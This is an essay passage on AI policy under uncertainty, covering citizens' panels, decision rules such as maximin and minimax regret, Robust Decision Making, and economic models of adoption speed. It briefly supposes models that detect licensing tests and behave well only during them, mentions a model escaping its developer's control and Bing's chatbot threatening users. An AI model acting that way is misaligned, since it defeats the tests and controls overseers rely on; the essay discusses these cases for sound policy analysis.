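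Judgements of fact and value are not always easy to separate. Experts make a value judgement when they choose which harms to count, and a tenant rejected by an algorithm may know facts the experts have missed. Officials can also consult the public on the wrong part of a decision. A British parliamentary committee recommended in September 2026 that Parliament ban some uses of AI and settle the details after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The public is better placed to say which uses to ban than to help define "emotional inference".

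### From a panel's finding to a rule

The Belgian panel held that AI should never make a decision alone and that a human must always be involved. As it stands, this would outlaw spam filters, so legislators would have to choose which decisions matter enough. A requirement might then read:

An organisation that uses an AI system to refuse a person a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment must tell the person that it did. If the person asks for a review within 30 days, an employee with the authority to reverse the refusal must examine the case and reply within 14 days. The organisation must be able to prove that the employee did so.

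The panel sets the principle that a person should not suffer a serious loss because of a machine's output alone. Legislators list the decisions it covers and put the burden of proof on the organisation. Experts test whether human review works, since a tired employee may approve whatever the system recommends. If reviewers in a trial caught only 1 in 100 planted errors, the rule would follow the panel's wording without giving people the protection the panel intended.

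A short qualification can weaken a right to human review. Colorado's governor said the working group's framework would let residents request human review of an adverse decision (Colorado Politics, *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, 2026). But the framework grants that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (The Sum & Substance, *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*), so a company could argue that a review would cost too much. Companies and educational institutions had warned that unlimited appeals would tie up most of their staff.

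They may have a point, but officials can estimate the cost. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 applications a year, a tenth of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes an employee paid $40 an hour half an hour. The lender would pay $100,000 a year, or $1 million if every refused applicant asked. Officials could take those figures back to the panel and ask whether its answer is still "always".

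### How public participation fails

A panel has no power if its organisers cannot say who will answer its recommendations, or by when. For example, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, some of them touching on AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the proposals will "inform" the Commission's work, which is too vague a promise for anyone to show that the Commission has broken it.

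In 2017, South Korea's government paused work on two nuclear reactors, asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them, and promised to respect the answer. About 36% of the panel were undecided at the start and about 3% at the end. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose only from 57% to 59%. The government resumed construction, although the president had campaigned against it.

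Briefing material can steer a panel even when every sentence in it is true. A legislator should check whether opponents of the policy helped to write the material and whether the public can read it. Academics and civil society groups vetted the material for the forum on AI agents, which is reassuring. But Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The list has no question about whether companies should release such agents yet.

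Public feeling can also shape laws too directly. In May 1991, after several severe dog attacks, the British government announced a ban on pit bull terriers and similar breeds. The House of Commons passed the bill in a single day in June. *Does the Dangerous Dogs Act Protect Against Animal Attacks?* (Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail, 1996) compared injuries at one emergency department before the law and two years after it, and found that the law had done little to protect the public. Most of the bites came from other breeds. An AI bill written in response to a single recent incident deserves suspicion for the same reason, particularly if nobody has checked how much of the wider problem it covers.

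### Speed, cost and standing panels

The slowness of deliberation, a common objection to using it for AI, matters when a panel is judging what current models can do. The EU's panels of 150 people take about three months, not counting recruitment. If AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by about three-quarters in that time. The delay matters much less when a panel is deciding whether a person may lose her home on a machine's decision alone. A three-month panel also need not have delayed Colorado's law, which the state spent two years amending and postponing.

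A standing panel would save time on recruiting and teaching people. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and developers would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. A government testing centre could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. However, lobbyists would have two years to try to influence 100 known people, who would also depend heavily on government and industry experts for their training.

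The German-speaking community in Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and choose topics for separate assemblies, which are newly drawn by lot and make the recommendations. The parliament has to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Because each assembly is new, lobbyists have less time to find its members, but the members have to learn their subject from the beginning.

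Costs vary widely. Britain's 2020 climate assembly cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or £4,800 each, while France's cost more than €5 million for 150, or over €33,000 each. For Frazier's council, paying 100 people $5,000 a month during the briefing alone would cost $1.5 million, not counting travel, staff or the two years of service. Online meetings are cheaper, but *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cautions that the evidence for deliberation reducing polarisation comes from face-to-face meetings.

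Simulating the public with AI would be faster and cheaper still, but it does not yet work well. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compared AI respondents with real ones in three surveys and found an average error of 12 percentage points, and 16 for Republicans. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce the South Korean panel with AI agents built from real participants' survey records. The real panel chose to complete the reactors, but after three rounds of debate, only 44% or 45% of the agents that took a side wanted to do so, depending on the simulation.

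## How to compare policies when probabilities are not agreed

A citizens' panel can tell a legislator which harms people find unacceptable, but she still has to choose a policy while experts disagree about how likely those harms are. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this. The rules can lead to different policies even when everyone accepts the same facts, so choosing a rule is partly a political decision.

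Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that a decision-maker should discard any dominated option, one that does no better than some alternative in any future and worse in at least one. This step is uncontroversial and doesn't require knowing any probabilities. For example, if two licensing schemes catch the same dangerous models and one always costs more, the decision-maker can drop the more expensive one. But no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

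### Four rules and one table

Suppose the legislator is comparing three policies across three possible futures. Under light rules, companies release models freely and pay for any harm afterwards. Under adjustable licensing, they need approval for each advanced model, and the regulator can tighten or relax its tests. A moratorium stops work on more capable models. In the benign future, AI brings large gains and little harm. In the mixed future, the harm is serious but limited. In the severe future, there is a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it.

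The scores below are invented. They combine money, lives and everything else the legislator cares about, and zero means no change from today. Each number in brackets is the policy's regret, the difference between its score and the best score available in that future.

| Policy | Benign | Mixed | Severe | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 (0) | 40 (15) | −400 (400) | −400 | 400 |
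| Adjustable licensing | 75 (25) | 55 (0) | −50 (50) | −50 | 50 |
| Moratorium | 20 (80) | 20 (35) | 0 (0) | 0 | 80 |

No policy here dominates another, so she needs a rule.

The **expected value** rule, which suits cases of risk, again uses the sum of p(j) × u(a, j), where u(a, j) is now policy a's score in future j. Suppose she gives the severe future a probability q and divides the rest equally between the other two. The expected values are then 70 − 470q for light rules, 65 − 115q for licensing and 20 − 20q for the moratorium. If q is 10%, they are 23, 53.5 and 18. Licensing is best when q is between about 1.4% and 47%. Below that range she should choose light rules, and above it the moratorium.

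**Maximin** requires no probabilities. She finds each policy's worst score, the minimum of u(a, j) over all j, and chooses the policy whose worst score is highest, which is the moratorium because it never scores below 0. The other scores in the table don't affect her choice, so she would still choose the moratorium if licensing scored a million in the benign future and only −1 in the severe one. The economist John Harsanyi objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that a New Yorker who followed the rule would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

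Under **minimax regret**, she calculates each regret as r(a, j) = [the highest score any policy achieves in future j] − u(a, j), then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That policy is licensing, with a largest regret of 50, against 80 for the moratorium and 400 for light rules. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. They do so, for example, when the best available score is the same in every future, because each regret is then a constant minus the policy's score. In the table, the best available score falls from 100 in the benign future to 0 in the severe one, and the two rules lead to different choices.

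**Robust satisficing** starts from a threshold t for an acceptable result. The decision-maker chooses the policy a whose result u(a, j) is at least t in the most futures j. If "acceptable" means no worse than today, t is 0, and she chooses the moratorium because it passes in all three futures, while the other policies each pass in two. If t is 50, licensing passes in two futures, light rules in one and the moratorium in none. If t is 80, only light rules pass in any future. An analyst can therefore get any of the three answers by moving the threshold, which is a reason to let a citizens' panel set it.

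### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the odds

Suppose one senator puts the probability of the severe future at 5% and another puts it at 40%. They may never agree, but under the scores used here, licensing has the highest expected value at any probability between 1.4% and 47%. If both senators accept the scores and choose by expected value, both will vote for licensing.

The senators can come to disagree even if neither changes her probability. Suppose models detect the licensing tests and behave well during them, so that licensing scores −200 in the severe future instead of −50. The first senator still prefers licensing, which has an expected value of about 52, against 46.5 for light rules. The second now prefers the moratorium, which has an expected value of 12, against −41 for licensing. The moratorium also becomes the minimax regret choice, because licensing's largest regret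 has risen to 200.

The two senators agree as long as licensing loses less than 67.5 points in the severe future. Their agreement depends on how well licensing works, which researchers can at least partly study. The senators could pay a team to hide dangerous abilities in models and count how many the licensing tests catch. The results would probably help them more than another survey of experts on the chance of catastrophe.

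### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that government should play safe when a catastrophe is possible, but its versions differ greatly. A weak version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A senator who accepts this version can't reject licensing merely because nobody has proved that the severe future will happen, but the declaration doesn't help her choose between licensing and a moratorium.

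In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens harm, even if the causes are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity, as Senator Schiff's licensing bill does. On the strictest reading, nobody may do anything until they have proved it safe.

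In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because precautions carry risks too. A moratorium could let a less careful country build the dangerous model first, and licensing also carries some risk of catastrophe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they readily imagine a machine out of control but rarely think of a drug that nobody invented.

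The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle must be applied consistently. If the mere possibility of harm justifies banning advanced AI, the mere possibility that the ban does harm rules out the ban. A legislator facing this deadlock should raise the standard of evidence for both harms, for example by requiring a plausible account of how each would come about, until the principle no longer rules out the precaution it is supposed to justify. This resolves the deadlock, though people will disagree about which accounts are plausible.

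Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he borrows three conditions from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic possibilities, which excludes fanciful disasters. Harsanyi's job offer example does not meet the conditions, because airlines' crash rates are well known and the better job is worth a lot to the person choosing.

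The AI case probably meets the condition about probabilities, but whether it meets the one about gains is much more doubtful. The moratorium guarantees a score of at least 0, but in the benign future it scores 55 points less than licensing, and a patient waiting for a cure would not consider that a small loss. The choice also depends on which outcomes people could hardly accept. If they could accept −50 but not −400, Gardiner's conditions give the legislator a reason to reject light rules but no reason to prefer the moratorium to licensing.

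Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that licensing cannot hold the loss to −50, because any policy that lets someone build superhuman AI ends in extinction. Gains would then hardly matter, since nobody would be alive to enjoy them. Gardiner's principle supports them only if extinction is a realistic possibility. A legislator cannot decide that without at least a rough judgement of probability, so Gardiner's version still depends partly on probabilities.

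### Robust Decision Making

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts use a model to find out where a policy would fail, without claiming to know which future will come. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The method has its roots in a dispute at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 1982. As a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged colleagues to predict the war with their computer models of combat. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight and not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use such insight was, and RAND researchers later developed RDM partly to answer that question.

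Analysts first work with decision-makers to set out the candidate policies, the uncertain factors, the results that matter and a model connecting them. In an early example from 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model simulated businesses choosing among energy technologies and had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly businesses learned from one another.

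Next they run every policy through many futures. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 and recorded each policy's regret in each one. The model reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 in every future, but emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed between futures by up to a factor of ten.

The analysts then look for the conditions under which each policy fails. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers first asked which combinations of warming and rainfall would push the chance of meeting a year's demand for water below 95%, instead of starting with a climate forecast. Those combinations lie on one side of a line on a graph, so climate scientists only had to judge which side the future was likely to fall on. Robalino and Lempert found that the tax alone did best when climate damage was small and clean technology spread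 easily without help. In most other conditions, the combined policy had lower regret.

Finally, the analysts revise the policy to fix its weaknesses and repeat the analysis. They also try to disprove their own conclusions. Robalino and Lempert, for example, had a computer program search for futures that would overturn theirs, and it found none.

The invented table allows a small version of this, in which we vary the probability q of the severe future and the share of the 400-point loss under light rules that licensing prevents (87.5% in the table). If q is 20%, licensing beats the moratorium on expected value only if it prevents at least 55% of the loss. If q is 40%, it has to prevent at least 83%. Licensing therefore does worse than the moratorium when a catastrophe is fairly likely and the tests miss much of the danger.

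If licensing prevents only half of the loss, it beats the moratorium only while q is below about 18%. An analyst might add government inspectors inside the companies. This would make every future 5 points worse but raise the share of the loss prevented to 85%, so the amended policy would beat the moratorium while q is below about 38%. She would then look for futures in which the inspectors fail, such as one where they hope to work for the companies they inspect. She could also add a trigger, an observable condition that automatically tightens the rules.

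### RDM and AI

Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative RDM analysis of a policy for frontier AI. RDM requires computational exploratory modelling, which means running a model under thousands of different assumptions. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, was written by someone who follows the field and had seen no such modelling in it. One person could easily miss a study, but Paz also calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

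*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct argument for using RDM on frontier AI. AI companies publish safety policies that set out which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. For example, Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response in current policies for a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Officials and companies might first discuss such a case during the crisis.

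Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each, when and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that clash. Companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds and lose the money if they fail to act. Companies might also lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list.

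The registry would use RDM's method of testing plans against many futures, but Mengesha does not run an RDM model. He bases the case for the registry on experience with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, where organisations agree in advance on whom to notify and how to work together. Those fields had decades of practice and clearer categories of accident, whereas an AI incident could start as a cyberattack and end as a failure of safety procedures in a biology laboratory.

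RAND itself has studied advanced AI mainly through tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. Participants had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. A companion report of the same title, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, covers a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Girven, one of the organisers, writes that the exercises should help governments test their assumptions and design measures that hold up under uncertainty. RDM has the same aim but produces different evidence. Exercises are good at exposing confusion over who is in charge, but ten of them on one scenario cannot show which combinations of conditions would make a licensing law fail.

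Two other RAND publications make a qualitative case for robustness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted mainly by language models under human direction, advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. It gives the example of defence planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open, as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down. This strategy resembles robust satisficing, with the avoidance of disaster as the threshold.

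Some recent work comes closer to RDM's method. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a way to find the points where a university's AI policy would fail. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to analyze policies at a scale that it argues would otherwise be prohibitively expensive, and lists problems with using language models for such tasks among its limitations. A language model can write thousands of futures cheaply, but in RDM the analyst must also be able to change one assumption at a time and see whether the policy still fails. That is difficult when the assumptions are embedded in a story.

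Climate researchers are much further ahead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of candidate policies under many different model structures and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which cuts emissions faster. The researchers had established models of the climate and the economy, and decades of data to check them against. No comparable model links a licensing rule to the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is no history of such catastrophes to test one against. An analyst could start with a narrower question, such as how many AI models a licensing office with 50 testers could examine at different rates of release.

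### Which futures go into the table

All of the rules that avoid probabilities are sensitive to the list of futures, so whoever draws up the list can decide the result without stating any probabilities. If the legislator removes the severe future from the table, she would choose light rules under minimax regret, because their largest regret is then 15, against 25 for licensing and 80 for the moratorium. She could instead keep the severe future and add one in which a rival country builds a dangerous model during the moratorium, with scores of −60 for light rules, −40 for licensing and −300 for the moratorium. She would then choose licensing under maximin, because the moratorium no longer has the best worst-case score.

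Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory requires the decision-maker to specify the possible states beforehand, so it leaves out any state the decision-maker hasn't thought of. RDM analysts reduce the problem by including futures that each side in the dispute believes in, and by searching for cases that would overturn their conclusions. But like any simulation, the search can find only failures that follow from what somebody has put into the model.

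Considering more futures does not always improve the comparison. Under maximin, anyone can defeat a policy by inventing a terrible future for it, so the parties need a standard for which futures are plausible. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that planners will settle on futures that seem probable and comfortable. They think preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

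### Does robust satisficing hide probabilities?

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise a deeper objection in *Tough enough?* (2022), asking whether robust satisficing depends on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. To find the policy that does acceptably well in the most futures, an analyst has to count futures, which gives each the same weight, as if all were equally likely.

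Suppose a result in the table is acceptable if its regret is 20 or less. Light rules pass in two futures out of three, and the other policies in one each. If an analyst then splits the severe future into three (a biological attack, a cyberattack and a loss of control over AI), each with the same scores as before, light rules pass in two futures out of five and the moratorium in three, so the moratorium wins. The ranking changes only because the split raises the weight of catastrophe from a third to three-fifths, though the analyst has learned nothing new about the world.

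RDM analysts can count probability distributions instead of futures, and ask over what range of probabilities a policy has an acceptable expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the idea to Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966, under which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value over the largest share of possible probabilities. But analysts still have to decide how to measure the range, and that choice can reverse the ranking. If q can be anything from 0 to 100% and every percentage point counts equally, the moratorium is best over 53% of the range, licensing over 46% and light rules over 1%. On a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, where the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%, light rules are best over 54%, licensing over 38% and the moratorium over 8%.

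If these weights are themselves probabilities, the analyst still needs a single estimate. Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who is unsure which probability is right can average them. A senator who thinks that 5% and 40% are equally likely to be the correct value of q should act as if q were 22.5%, so she could have used expected value from the start.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. Savage's argument assumes that exactly one of the distributions is correct and that the senator does not know which. But the evidence may be too thin to support exact probabilities, in which case the whole set of distributions best describes what she should believe. The weights then measure how much of the set favours a policy, much as a vote count measures a committee's support for a proposal, not the chance that any member is right.

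Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this answer works. Writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The answer also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because one of the futures really will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that it is then harder to rebut the charge that the method assumes probabilities without saying so. Even where their answer succeeds, it does not settle which scale to use, and in the example above the scale determines the policy.

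Mogensen and Thorstad also explain why anyone should look for acceptable results instead of the best ones, by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Starr's criterion works like an ordinary election, in which each voter names a favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter may support several options. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly and the tax alone will win. With approval voting, they can support both versions. Being able to do so is valuable in policy analysis because anyone can divide one policy into several slightly different ones.

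The defence works only if the threshold is fixed. RDM analysts usually define an acceptable result by its regret, which can change when someone adds an option. Suppose a lobbyist persuades the legislator to consider a fourth policy, a moratorium combined with a very expensive programme to protect hospitals and power grids, which scores 0, 0 and 40. Its largest regret is 100, so she would reject it under minimax regret. But adding it raises licensing's largest regret from 50 to 90 while the moratorium's stays at 80, so she switches from licensing to the moratorium because of an option she rejects.

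Lempert and his colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the problem of added options more serious. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. They concede that a voting method without a threshold might be better than approval voting.

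Lempert and his colleagues also defend RDM by saying that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and does not determine the best strategy. Helgeson agrees that many such methods have no clear decision rule and are mainly useful for structuring the decision. Used in this way, RDM does not require anyone to count futures. The legislator can learn from it that, if the severe future has a probability of 20%, licensing is worse than a moratorium when licensing prevents less than 55% of the loss. She still has to judge whether the tests are likely to be that poor, but she can get evidence on that before she votes.

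## Whether to act now or wait for evidence

Evidence on how well licensing tests work might take a year to collect, and a legislator who waits for it lets companies keep releasing unlicensed models in the meantime. Whether she should wait depends on what she would learn in that year and how much of the damage from a mistake she could later undo.

### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave economists the standard way of thinking about whether to act now or wait in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government can later build on unspoilt land it preserves now, but it cannot restore land it has built on. Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

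Suppose a dam is worth 20, and the valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. A government choosing today would build the dam, because 20 is more than the valley's average value of 15. If it could learn the valley's value by waiting a year, it would build if the valley was worth 0 and preserve it if it was worth 30, for an average of 25. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 5, which is called its option value. The government should wait unless the delay loses more than that.

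People on both sides of the AI debate can argue from irreversibility. Some harm from AI would be permanent. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, which is a reason to restrict such releases until more is known. But bad rules can also be hard to undo. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is still in force. And repealing a rule that delayed a medicine by a year will not help the patients who died during that year.

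### When acting early is worth it

Suppose a government has to decide whether to impose a rule on advanced AI this year or next. If the danger isn't real, a year of the rule does c = 10 units of harm and achieves nothing. If the danger is real, a year without the rule does H = 60 units of harm, after subtracting the harm the rule itself would have done. By the end of the year everyone will know whether the danger is real, and the government will introduce, keep or repeal the rule accordingly.

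If the danger has probability p, acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c and waiting has one of p × H. Acting now is better when p is greater than c/(c + H), which is 10/70, or 14%. The threshold moves if a mistake has lasting effects:

| Situation | c | H | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Half the rule's cost again persists after repeal | 15 | 60 | 20% |
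| Harm doubles during the delay | 10 | 120 | 8% |
| Nobody can repeal the rule for ten years | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Harm from the first year continues for ten years | 10 | 600 | 2% |
| Both the rule and the harm last ten years | 100 | 600 | 14% |

In the last row, the threshold returns to its original value. A legislator therefore has to weigh the possibility that harm from AI may be irreversible against the difficulty of repealing a bad law, because neither is enough to decide the question alone. She can also change the comparison by making the law expire unless Congress renews it, which lowers c.

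The calculation changes if waiting reveals nothing. A government that puts the danger at 17% and faces the costs in the second row should wait if the truth will be known in a year, because acting now has an expected loss of 12.5 and waiting has one of 10.2. If the truth will never be known, the government will never have grounds to repeal the rule, so the cost that persists after repeal does not arise. The expected loss is then 8.3 a year with the rule and 10.2 a year without it, so the government should act at once.

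Advocates of waiting should say what evidence they expect, when it will arrive and who is collecting it, because time alone may not settle the question. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers.

### What the economic models recommend

Three economic models of AI have quite different implications for how fast to proceed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back.

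In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%. It would do damage worth between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

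In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt a new technology when its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt it first. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because the model assumes that its capacity for harm grows with its capabilities. When they assume instead that the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption. Unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

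Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their results, and the 40 years should not be taken as a forecast. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, their formula gives full adoption in about 12 years, because a period without disaster becomes reassuring much sooner. They also treat AI as one technology that either is or is not disastrous, but ten years without disaster from weak models may be little evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

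The model also assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only through use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

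Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and the harm, if it is real, costs 40 in each. A government that puts the probability of harm at 28% expects to lose 1.2 in the first period if it allows full adoption. But it will then know whether the harm is real. If it is, the government withdraws AI, and if AI is safe (a 72% chance), it gains 10 in the second period. The expected total is −1.2 + 7.2 = 6, so the government should allow full adoption even though it expects to lose at first.

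If adoption is irreversible, the same government should start with only about 43% of the economy, which is enough for a fair chance of discovering the harm. A more optimistic government, which puts the probability at 20%, would have allowed full adoption if it had no chance of learning anything. Since it can learn, it should start with two-thirds. Gans summarises how learning affects the best speed of early adoption:

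| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| As time passes | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In a separate paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm after it occurs works better than early restrictions in many scenarios. This is plausible when a company can afford the damages and a court can trace the harm to it. But liability would do little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or stop the courts from functioning.

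Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, leaves learning out of the model because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Society chooses only how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. In the model, society should stop when a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth more than the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, the ratio is 10 and society should run the AI for a while, but if the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5 and society should not start.

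How long society should run the AI at the lower risk depends on how quickly people value extra consumption less as they grow richer. If they value each doubling of consumption equally, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, in line with another standard assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. The model is mainly useful for showing how sharply the answer changes within the range over which experts disagree.

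People would also accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives, because they do not tire of extra years as they tire of extra consumption. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones as saying that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. His original model does not include the option of pausing to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that a pause of some length is best under certain assumptions.

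These economists give different advice mainly because they are thinking of different harms. Gans's model suits a harm such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which appears only when many people use them and can be reduced by changing the product. Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits better where users cannot easily give up the technology and researchers can learn about the danger before it is widely used, for example by testing whether an AI model helps novices make a pathogen. Jones's model is about extinction. A government could reasonably let chatbots spread while restricting the release of model weights. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both time and use, and recommends a cap on how fast a technology may grow.

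All three models also assume that life without AI is safe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. For instance, if AI would help prevent the next pandemic, a delay leaves people exposed for longer.

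### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. He said AI policy had to be based on empirical evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should hold the risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

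Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and a record without accidents can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

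Industries have exploited such gaps before. Casper and colleagues describe how companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted doubt about the science and then called for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose.

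The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. Tobacco companies disputed evidence about people who had already fallen ill. Nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe, so someone who asks for more evidence is not necessarily hiding anything. An author's shares in a company are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The comparison works better for what companies already know, such as their own test results and how people use their products.

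Casper and colleagues want governments to take evidence into account. They distinguish rules on what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules on how they do it, such as a duty to document their tests. A lack of evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a documentation duty sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government institute for AI.

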